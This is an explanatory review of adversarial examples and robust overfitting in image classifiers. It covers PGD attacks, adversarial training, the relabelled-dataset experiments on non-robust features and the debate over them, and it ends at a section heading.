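# Target-class features in adversarial examples and robust overfitting

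## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small allowed distance, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are altered photographs. An attacker can change the pixel values in a picture of a dog so slightly that people hardly notice and still see a dog, but a classifier that had labeled the picture correctly now labels it "cat". Researchers disagree about what the alteration does. It may add a faint pattern that really is associated with cats in photographs, which the model detects and people overlook. Or it may add nothing related to cats and only exploit something false that the model learned.

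Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, trains a model on such examples with their correct labels. When this training runs for long, the model keeps getting better at withstanding attacks on its training images but becomes more vulnerable to attacks on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and the model seems to be learning something false. Most of the evidence on adversarial examples and robust overfitting comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs.

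### How an attack works

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, from untargeted attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong class. An untargeted attack still ends in a particular wrong class, so both kinds push an input towards a target class, whether or not the attacker chose it.

Most attacks on image classifiers use the same tool as training does, the gradient of a loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as a model with parameters $\theta$ gives less probability to the label $y$ for the input $x$. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the pixels to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one such method the standard: projected gradient descent,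 or PGD. Its update rule is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right).$$

Here $x^k$ is the picture after $k$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps the direction of that effect but not its size, so every value moves by the same step $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the picture back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step takes it outside the allowed set. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed set. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that class.

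The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually receive these numbers divided by 255. The attacker can therefore change each red, green and blue value by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. That is about 3 per cent of the full range, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by this much. A common alternative limits the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, to 128/255, or about 0.5. This is a much tighter limit, since an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

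A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might have succeeded. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested how much PGD's results depend on its random starting point. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for five images from each of their test sets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This evidence does not rule out a stronger attack, so robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly, always refers to a stated attack. The usual test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

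The definition of an adversarial example also assumes that the original label still fits the altered picture, which is not always true on CIFAR-10. In a small study with human participants, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people correctly classified about 90 per cent of images attacked with AutoAttack, and attributed the remaining errors to pictures that no longer matched their label. Some perturbations within the benchmark's limits therefore change what people see. If the perturbations in the other 90 per cent add real features of another class, those features are patterns that people do not use to classify the images.

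### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds, for each image $x$ with label $y$, the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss. The outer part finds the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data distribution $D$. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed attack would work.

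In practice, training alternates between the two parts. Each update takes a small batch of training images, often 128, and runs PGD on them against the current model, starting from a random perturbation of each image and typically taking ten steps of size 2/255. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images with their original, correct labels, so a dog image that the attack has pushed to "cat" is still labeled "dog". Because each update changes the model, the perturbations have to be computed afresh for every batch. With ten attack steps, an update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

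It is not obvious that this procedure solves the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the model. But the theorem assumes a smoothly differentiable loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for neural networks trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily and dropped sharply whenever they reduced the size of the training steps. They took this as a sign that the classifier was becoming more robust. Their CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 87.3 per cent of clean test images, and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack.

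### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Testing whether a perturbation adds something cat-like requires a definition of "cat-like" that does not depend on human perception. Most later work uses the definition that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, such as cat and dog, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It might measure how furry an image is, or some texture that has no name.

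A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

In words: on average over ordinary images, the feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs, and ρ measures how strongly. Such a feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[m(x,y)\right] \ge \gamma,\qquad m(x,y)=\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta).$$

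Here $m(x,y)$ is the value of $y\cdot f$ after the attacker has perturbed the image within the allowed set $\Delta(x)$ to weaken the feature as much as possible. The feature must still correlate with the correct class on average. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the class on ordinary data, but allowed perturbations can reverse its correlation with the class.

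A weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, is a simple example of a feature that can be both informative and fragile. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers $y\cdot f(x)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This reduces a usefulness of ρ to $\rho - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Patterns that draw a little on every pixel have a large $\lVert w\rVert_1$, so even a small ε can make their usefulness negative. Whether a pattern is robust depends on the size of the attack, so the same pattern can be robust at ε = 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

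Ordinary training does not penalize reliance on fragile patterns. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of features, and any useful feature helps to lower the loss, robust or not. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features, because the inner maximization perturbs inputs so that these features point to the wrong class. On this account, a robust model gives up some useful information, and robust models do tend to be less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate. The gap is consistent with this account, but it could also arise because separating the classes robustly is a harder task, one that Mądry and colleagues had already found needs larger networks.

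The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the intuition behind it. Ilyas and colleagues note that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one could also meet the definition, and an attacker could flip that mixture without adding any features of the target class. They argue that such mixtures cannot explain their main experiment, in which classifiers trained on adversarial examples labelled with the target class worked on ordinary images. They also accept that some adversarial examples may arise in other ways. NIST lists reliance on non-robust features as a possible explanation for adversarial examples.

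### How robust overfitting came to light

Mądry and colleagues had tracked the loss on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and also tracked robust error on test images. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling.

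The pattern also held on the image datasets SVHN (house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and the much larger ImageNet. The table gives robust test error in per cent. "Best" is the lowest value during training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ limit was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, final |
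|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The ImageNet figures are the most striking but need the most caution. Rice and colleagues continued training from published models instead of starting from scratch, and the final ℓ∞ error had a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for CIFAR-10. The "best" values were also chosen on the test set, which makes a model look better than it is. To check this effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for a smaller network and used them to choose the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9 per cent, against 46.7 for the best one chosen on the test set, so the early peak is not an artefact of choosing on the test set.

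Robust overfitting need not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, error on unaltered test images fell slightly between the best checkpoint and the end of training, from 13.9 to 13.4 per cent, while robust error rose by 8 points. What the model learns late in training makes its predictions easier to change with adversarial perturbations, without making it worse at classifying unaltered images.

Rice and colleagues also distinguished robust overfitting from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model trained against a weak single-step attack adapts to that attack and its accuracy collapses under a stronger one, even on the training images. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and appears only on unseen images.

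Robust accuracy has since improved. The robust test error of 43.2 per cent corresponds to a robust accuracy of 56.8 per cent under a ten-step PGD attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28 per cent at the same ε under the stricter AutoAttack, and 93.6 per cent on clean images. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, one that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

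### The role of the learning rate

Robust overfitting began so soon after the first cut in the learning rate that the cut seemed a likely cause. Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules on CIFAR-10. One lowered the rate in ten small stages over 500 epochs, another lowered it linearly, and another followed a cosine curve. Robust overfitting appeared with all of them. The gentler schedules made the learning curves smoother, but their best checkpoints were worse than the abrupt schedule's best. A cyclic schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls to zero, gave its best result near the end of training, but stretching it over more epochs made the result worse.

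In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the learning rate constant throughout training, and robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed level. When they cut the rate at different points in training, the decline began right after the cut each time. This is good evidence that cutting the learning rate triggers the decline and doesn't just happen to coincide with it at epoch 100.

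The learning-rate decay itself probably matters less than the small steps that follow it. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues began with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust overfitting started before any decay. In the ℓ2 case, robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch. They suggest that the initial learning rate on SVHN was already below the threshold at which robust overfitting begins. Small steps can let a model fit individual training examples more closely, but explanations differ on what it fits when it does so.

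### Why ordinary training is different

In ordinary training, networks often reach zero training error and still do well on new data. This is usually called benign overfitting (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). So practitioners train for as long as their resources allow, and this seldom lowers test accuracy.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that this needs no new theory. A very flexible model can generalize well as long as it has a soft preference for simple solutions, so that it uses its spare capacity only when simpler solutions don't fit the data. Wilson shows the same behaviour in much simpler models. A degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly.

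The same models, trained with much the same recipes, lose this protection once adversarial examples replace clean ones. Network size does not explain the loss. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, robust error fell from 43.2 to 41.8 per cent at the best checkpoint and from 51.4 to 48.8 per cent at the end of training. Larger networks did better throughout, but every one still got worse with long training.

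Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss under adversarial training. The bound grows with the number of training steps and contains a term that increases with the permitted size of the perturbation. It therefore allows for robust overfitting, and for more of it under larger perturbations. But it does not show that a gap must occur, or what the model has learned when one does. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have since proposed explanations based on particular subsets of adversarial examples, training stability and training dynamics.

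### Two questions and their connection

The two questions are then what a perturbation contains and why robustness decays. These could have unrelated answers, but adversarial training connects them. It trains the model on the perturbations, so the model can learn from whatever they contain.

Wang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to false mappings between features and labels. Suppose the perturbation on a dog image contains faint but real features of cats, the target class. The image is still labeled "dog" in training, so a model that fits it closely enough may learn to associate those cat features with dogs. This association lowers the training loss but is wrong for every new picture of a cat. If perturbations contain no features of the target class, this explanation fails, and robust overfitting must have another cause, perhaps the labels or the images themselves.

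The contents of a perturbation also depend on what the model has already learned. If a model has linked cat features with the label "dog", an attacker may only need to strengthen features that cats already have to make it misclassify a cat, without adding any dog features. The contents of perturbations could therefore differ between two checkpoints of the same training run, so a finding about attacks on the best checkpoint, or on an ordinary model not trained on adversarial examples, might not hold for the final checkpoint.

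## The view that perturbations carry features of the target class

If a perturbation that makes a model classify a dog as a cat adds real cat features to the image, a new model should be able to learn to recognize cats from those features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with perturbations made against an ordinarily trained model. They trained new classifiers on images whose only useful link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation, then tested the classifiers on clean, correctly labeled images. The results are still the main evidence for the view.

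### The two relabelled datasets

The experiment starts with an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a nearby image that the classifier put firmly in that class:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t).$$

Each altered image was labeled as its target class $t$. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was limited to 0.5, so people still see the original object and almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to them. A new classifier was then trained from scratch on this set, using standard training without further attacks.

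They built two such datasets, which differ only in how they chose $t$. In the random-target dataset, they drew $t$ at random from all the classes. In the shifted dataset, $t$ is always the next class in the list, and the last class wraps round to the first. In CIFAR-10's usual order, every cat gets the label "deer" and every deer gets the label "dog".

The table shows accuracy in per cent on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

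| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Shifted dataset | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that dataset draws on are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the test set, a model could score 58 per cent by getting only the dogs right.

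The shifted dataset gives lower accuracy than random targets do, but stronger evidence that perturbations carry features of the target class. With random targets, a picture of a dog is equally likely to have any of the ten labels, so the visible object neither helps nor misleads the model. In the shifted dataset, the visible object predicts the label perfectly. A model could fit the whole training set by learning rules such as labelling dogs as frogs, but it would then get almost every clean test image wrong. To reach 43.7 per cent, it has to learn from the perturbations even though it could fit the training set without them.

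Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the new CIFAR-10 classifier gave clean test images the shifted label. It did so 16.2 per cent of the time, and gave the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time. The classifier therefore relied more on what it had learned from the perturbations than on what it had learned from the visible features, although perturbations made against an adversarially trained model produced the opposite result. The accuracy also carried over to CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that other researchers collected to resemble the original. Classifiers scored 55 per cent on it after training on random targets and 44 per cent after training on shifted ones, so the results are unlikely to depend on peculiarities of one test set.

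### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a model can learn correct labels from a training set in which every label is wrong. Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with equal probability. One robust coordinate, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability 0.85 and $-y$ otherwise. The other 400 coordinates are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1. Each weak coordinate alone gives the right class only 54 per cent of the time.

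The best classifier for this data adds up the evidence from all coordinates as log odds. A weak coordinate with value $x_i$ contributes $0.2x_i$, and the robust one contributes $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ in the direction of its sign:

$$s(x) = 0.2\sum_{i=1}^{400} x_i + 1.73\,x_0.$$

The classifier outputs "cat" if $s(x)$ is positive. The weak part of the sum has mean $8y$ and standard deviation 4, so the weak coordinates alone give the right class 97.7 per cent of the time. Adding $x_0$ raises the accuracy to 98.5 per cent.

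An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1, so $x_0$ keeps its sign. But the attacker can shift the mean of every weak coordinate from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 5.1 per cent. The weak coordinates are useful, non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them.

To build the fully mislabelled set, shift the weak coordinates of each example in this way, leave $x_0$ alone, and use the wrong class $t = -y$ as the label. With only two classes, this is the counterpart of the shifted dataset. The weak coordinates now have mean $0.1t$, so they point to the new label just as they pointed to the old one in the clean data. The robust coordinate agrees with the new label only 15 per cent of the time. The best classifier for this set therefore counts $x_0$ as evidence for the opposite class:

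$$s'(x) = 0.2\sum_{i=1}^{400} x_i - 1.73\,x_0.$$

On clean data it is wrong about $x_0$ and right about the other 400 coordinates. Its accuracy is

$$0.85\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{8-1.73}{4}\right) + 0.15\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{8+1.73}{4}\right) \approx 0.949,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that has never seen a correct label gets about 95 per cent of clean examples right. With random targets, $x_0$ would be unrelated to the label, the best classifier would ignore it, and clean accuracy would be 97.7 per cent. The gap between the two figures is the cost of the misleading robust feature.

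The outcome is very different if the weak coordinates have mean zero for both classes and the original classifier relies on them only because of chance patterns in its training data. The attacker shifts each one by 0.2 in whichever direction that classifier associates with $t$. The new classifier can then fit the mislabelled set almost perfectly using these shifts, but on clean data the same coordinates are pure noise. Its accuracy there is about 44 per cent, slightly below chance, because all it has learned about real data is to associate $x_0$ with the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, argue more generally that if adversarial examples exploited only features that don't generalize, a classifier trained on them would not generalize either. The same argument excludes the mixed features that the formal definition allows, since an attack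 could flip only their useless part.

The example shows how the presence or absence of hundreds of weak but real features would affect clean accuracy. Because it assumes these features, it cannot show that photographs contain them, but the 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is what one would expect if they do.

### Adversarial examples as training-set poisons

If the altered examples keep their original labels, the weak coordinates point to the wrong class and $x_0$ to the right one. The same calculation predicts that the best classifier for these examples is the exact reverse of $s'$, which gets only 5.1 per cent of clean examples right.

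Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment on real images in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They were studying data poisoning, which means altering training data so that models trained on it fail. A social media company might, for example, want to make the photographs its users publish useless for training. Fowl and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 250 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, then trained a new ResNet-18 on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The new model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 6.25 per cent, compared with 94.56 per cent after training on clean images. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy only to 90.52 per cent, so the damage comes from what the perturbations contain rather than their size.

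The new network classified 99.99 per cent of the altered training images correctly but only about 6 per cent of the same images without their perturbations. When Fowl and colleagues changed only the labels, giving each altered image the class that the attacked network had assigned to it, clean accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent.

The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence. In another version of the experiment, the attack pushed every image of one class towards the same target class. If it pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network later classified clean cats as "dog". Cat features in the dog pictures would explain this.

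These mistakes are the kind of false mappings that Wang and colleagues blame for robust overfitting, and here the network learned them directly from perturbed images with correct labels. But Fowl and colleagues fixed their perturbations before training began, whereas adversarial training keeps replacing them. When they used adversarial training on the poisoned images, clean accuracy recovered to 83.01 per cent. Their experiment therefore shows that a network can learn false mappings from fixed perturbations, but not whether it does so when the perturbations keep changing.

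### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others that have a different architecture or were trained on different images. This is easier to explain if perturbations carry features of the data than if they exploit quirks of a single training run, because models trained on similar data probably learn many of the same features.

Ilyas and colleagues used this idea to predict that architectures better at picking up the features a ResNet-50 uses would learn more from a shifted dataset made with a ResNet-50. Ordinarily trained versions of these architectures should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for that ResNet-50. The researchers tested five architectures, and those with higher clean accuracy after training on the shifted dataset were also more easily fooled by the transferred adversarial examples. This remained true when they counted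 an attack as successful only if the attacked model chose the intended target class.

A correlation across only five architectures cannot prove that shared features cause transfer, but it is evidence against the alternative that similar architectures merely share the same quirks. Shared quirks would explain the increase in transfer but not the accompanying increase in accuracy on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues add that Preetum Nakkiran's deliberately non-transferable perturbations fit the trend, since new models learned nothing useful from them.

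Universal perturbations also fit this view. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes most images towards the same target class, whereas an ordinary perturbation is made for one image. When magnified, universal perturbations show shapes that resemble birds, dogs' heads or the outlines of cars, while ordinary ones look like noise. Because universal perturbations look far more meaningful to people, one might expect them to teach a new model more about the target class too.

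Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found the opposite. They built random-target datasets from ImageNet-M10, which has ten broad classes. Training on ordinary perturbations gave a clean accuracy of 74.5 per cent, while training on universal ones gave only 23.2 per cent. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other models. They then made perturbations that had to work on groups of images at once, and accuracy fell from 74.5 per cent for single images to 57.4 per cent for groups of eight and 21.8 per cent for groups of 32. Most of the useful signal seems to depend on fitting the perturbation to the individual image. Whether people can recognize the target class in a perturbation is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

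### Leakage of robust features

A perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can weaken or strengthen one slightly, and a new classifier might learn from that change. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, the average product of feature and label is zero. If the attacker can move the feature by 0.1 towards the target class, the average becomes 0.1. This correlation is small but has the correct sign, and a model that detects it will classify clean images correctly using a robust feature. Its accuracy on clean images would then not be evidence for non-robust features.

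Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 using the ten features of a robust linear classifier. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so one can calculate exactly how far an attacker can move it. Goh trained a linear classifier on these features alone. It scored 23.5 per cent on clean test images after training on the random-target dataset, but only 6.81 per cent after training on the shifted dataset, which is worse than guessing.

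Goh compares the 23.5 per cent accuracy from robust features alone with a total accuracy of 88 per cent. That total matches the Restricted ImageNet result, but the CIFAR-10 figure in Ilyas and colleagues' paper is 63.3 per cent. Using the CIFAR-10 figure, robust features alone recover about a quarter of the gain over the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound because non-linear robust features might leak more. However, he required robustness only to perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 0.25, half the limit used to build the dataset, so the actual perturbations may be able to reverse some of his features.

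Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was one of their reasons for building the shifted dataset. In that dataset, the cat-and-dog feature starts with an average product of −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, so a model that relies on the feature still learns the wrong direction. Leakage can therefore explain part of the 63.3 per cent but none of the 43.7 per cent, and the argument depends mostly on the shifted dataset.

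The shifted result is also the more stable of the two. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments with a WideResNet, a different architecture. Under an ℓ2 limit, accuracy was 77.1 per cent with random targets, well above the original figure, and 42.8 per cent with shifted ones, almost the same as before. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the figures were 77.2 and 51.5 per cent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the shifted dataset gave 38.4 per cent under the ℓ2 limit but only 10.3 per cent, no better than guessing, under the ℓ∞ limit. The visible shape of a digit may be so easy to learn that a model uses little else.

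*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) replicated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound images and tissue slides, with perturbations of at most 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes, classifiers trained on the relabelled data reached a balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, of 59.24 per cent. Guessing would give 11 per cent, and training on the original images and labels gave 88.55 per cent. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, they reached 81.62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was also well above chance on the other three collections. Because the study used only random targets and had no shifted version, it is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from leakage.

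Mouton and colleagues also tested the classifiers on images with added noise, blur, compression and changes in contrast. The classifiers trained only on perturbations usually did barely better than chance. The features they had learned were real in that they predicted the class of new images from the same source, but most no longer did so after everyday changes in image quality. They still fit the definition of a useful feature, which refers to only one data distribution.

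### Distillation from the original model

An attacker computes perturbations from the gradients of the original classifier. A new classifier trained on them might therefore just be copying that model, a process known as distillation. Eric Wallace raised this objection in a 2019 comment on the paper. He showed that new models could also learn from unperturbed images that another model had mislabelled.

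Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new classifier cannot be copying the original one's weights, because the experiment works across different architectures. They argue that it can only be learning the same features, which is their own hypothesis. If those features were useless on new images, a classifier that learned them would do badly on the test set.

The two experiments also differ in where the new model gets its information. In Wallace's experiments, it comes through the labels. In Engstrom and colleagues' example, a model may call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, so the wrong label still carries accurate information about how frog pictures tend to look. In the relabelled datasets, the labels are chosen at random or by a fixed rule, independently of the original classifier, so anything the new classifier learns from the original one must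 come through the perturbations. Wallace's result shows that a model can learn from wrong labels in more than one way, but it does not explain why training on the shifted dataset works.

A subtler version of the objection is that perturbations might reveal where the original model draws the boundary between classes without containing any features of those classes. This is a serious possibility for a linear model with $d$ inputs, because its outputs on $d+1$ random, meaningless points can be enough to recover it. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that this works for deep networks, citing a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Fowl and colleagues tested the idea with real images by having their CIFAR-10 network label pictures of house numbers from SVHN and training a new network on them. The new network's CIFAR-10 accuracy was far below that of a network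 trained on the relabelled adversarial examples. This is evidence against the objection but doesn't settle it, because house numbers look so unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 that their labels may reveal little about the boundary near those images.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers another explanation, which is purely geometric. In this model, natural images lie close to a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and a network's decision boundary runs along that surface with shallow dents around the training examples. For example, if a network separates cats from bowls of guacamole, its boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamoles, so an attack only has to push a cat down or a guacamole up. A new network is then trained on the lowered cats, labelled "guacamole", and the raised guacamoles, labelled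 "cat". Its boundary has to pass above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles. This puts the original cats on the "cat" side again, although the new network has never seen a correctly labelled cat.

This account describes how the method can work for the training images, but the new classifiers also correctly classify test images that neither network has seen. That requires the "up" direction to relate consistently to image content across the whole dataset. A direction that predicts the class of new images is very close to what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature, so the two accounts may differ more in how they describe the facts than in the facts themselves.

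### Why learning from perturbations works

For simple networks, Kumano and colleagues could derive what a perturbation contains. They considered a network with one hidden layer and two classes, $y = \pm1$, whose training images are almost uncorrelated with each other. An earlier theorem states that such a network, after very long training, classifies an image $z$ by the sign of

$$f(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

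with positive weights $\lambda_n$. The inner product $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ measures how similar $z$ is to training image $x_n$, and each similarity counts for the class of that training image. The strongest perturbation towards a target class $t_n$ follows the gradient of $f$:

$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \right\rVert}.$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images. To push a picture towards "cat", the attacker adds all the training images of cats and subtracts all those of dogs, at very low intensity. The sum of thousands of photographs looks like noise to a person, but it still contains whatever distinguishes the two groups.

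If a new network trains on the altered images $x_n + \eta_n$ with the labels $t_n$, the same theorem gives its decision rule, with new positive weights $\mu_n$:

$$\sum_n \mu_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_n \mu_n}{\left\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\rVert}\, f(z).$$

The left part comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The right part comes from the perturbations and equals the original network's rule multiplied by a positive number. The target labels cancel in it because each one occurs twice, in the perturbation and in the training label, and $t_n^2 = 1$. So every example, whatever its label, pulls the new network towards the original rule.

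With random targets, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel out. For a typical test image with $d$ pixel values and $N$ training images, they are at most of order $d/N$ after scaling, while the perturbation part is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$ and is therefore larger once there is enough data. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images. With fully flipped labels, the contributions of the visible images do not cancel, and both parts grow at the same rate. To cover this case, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features. The theory is therefore weakest for the shifted dataset, even though that dataset provides the strongest experimental evidence.

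The proof also requires perturbations much smaller than those in real attacks. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed this restriction and the assumption of uncorrelated images. This later result holds for any data distribution if the hidden layer is wide enough that its weights change very little during training. A perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, now with a small remainder, and the weights are larger for images similar to the one under attack. The new and the original network agree on a test image if it is far enough from both decision boundaries and two explicit functions of the training data have the same sign at that image. More pixels always help, while larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

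Both papers deal with shallow networks and sums of raw pixel values, whereas deep networks respond to more complex patterns. The difference shows up in experiments. The first paper predicts that a network can learn from perturbations added to random noise, without any natural images. Networks trained this way reached about 28 to 33 per cent accuracy on MNIST but did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural images for a network to learn anything from it that applies to them.

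The theorems show that the new network agrees with the original one, but not that either has learned something true. In one experiment in the first paper, the original network was trained on random noise with random labels, so there was no real pattern to find and it could only memorize them. Networks trained only on fresh noise with added perturbations still reproduced up to 99 per cent of those labels. Wallace's description is accurate in this setting, since the perturbations pass on whatever the original network has learned, true or not. On CIFAR-10 the features must be real because the new classifiers also succeed on test images that the original network never saw. If a network has memorized part of its training data or learned false mappings, its perturbations could carry those as well.

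## The view that perturbations exploit errors of one model

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary attacks add features of the target class, but not that every attack must. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) argued that classifiers also have weaknesses that are specific to one trained model and unrelated to the target class. An adversarial example that exploits such a weakness is called an adversarial bug. As evidence, Nakkiran presented perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a toy dataset without fragile patterns on which a standard network still becomes fragile.

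### Perturbations that fool only one network

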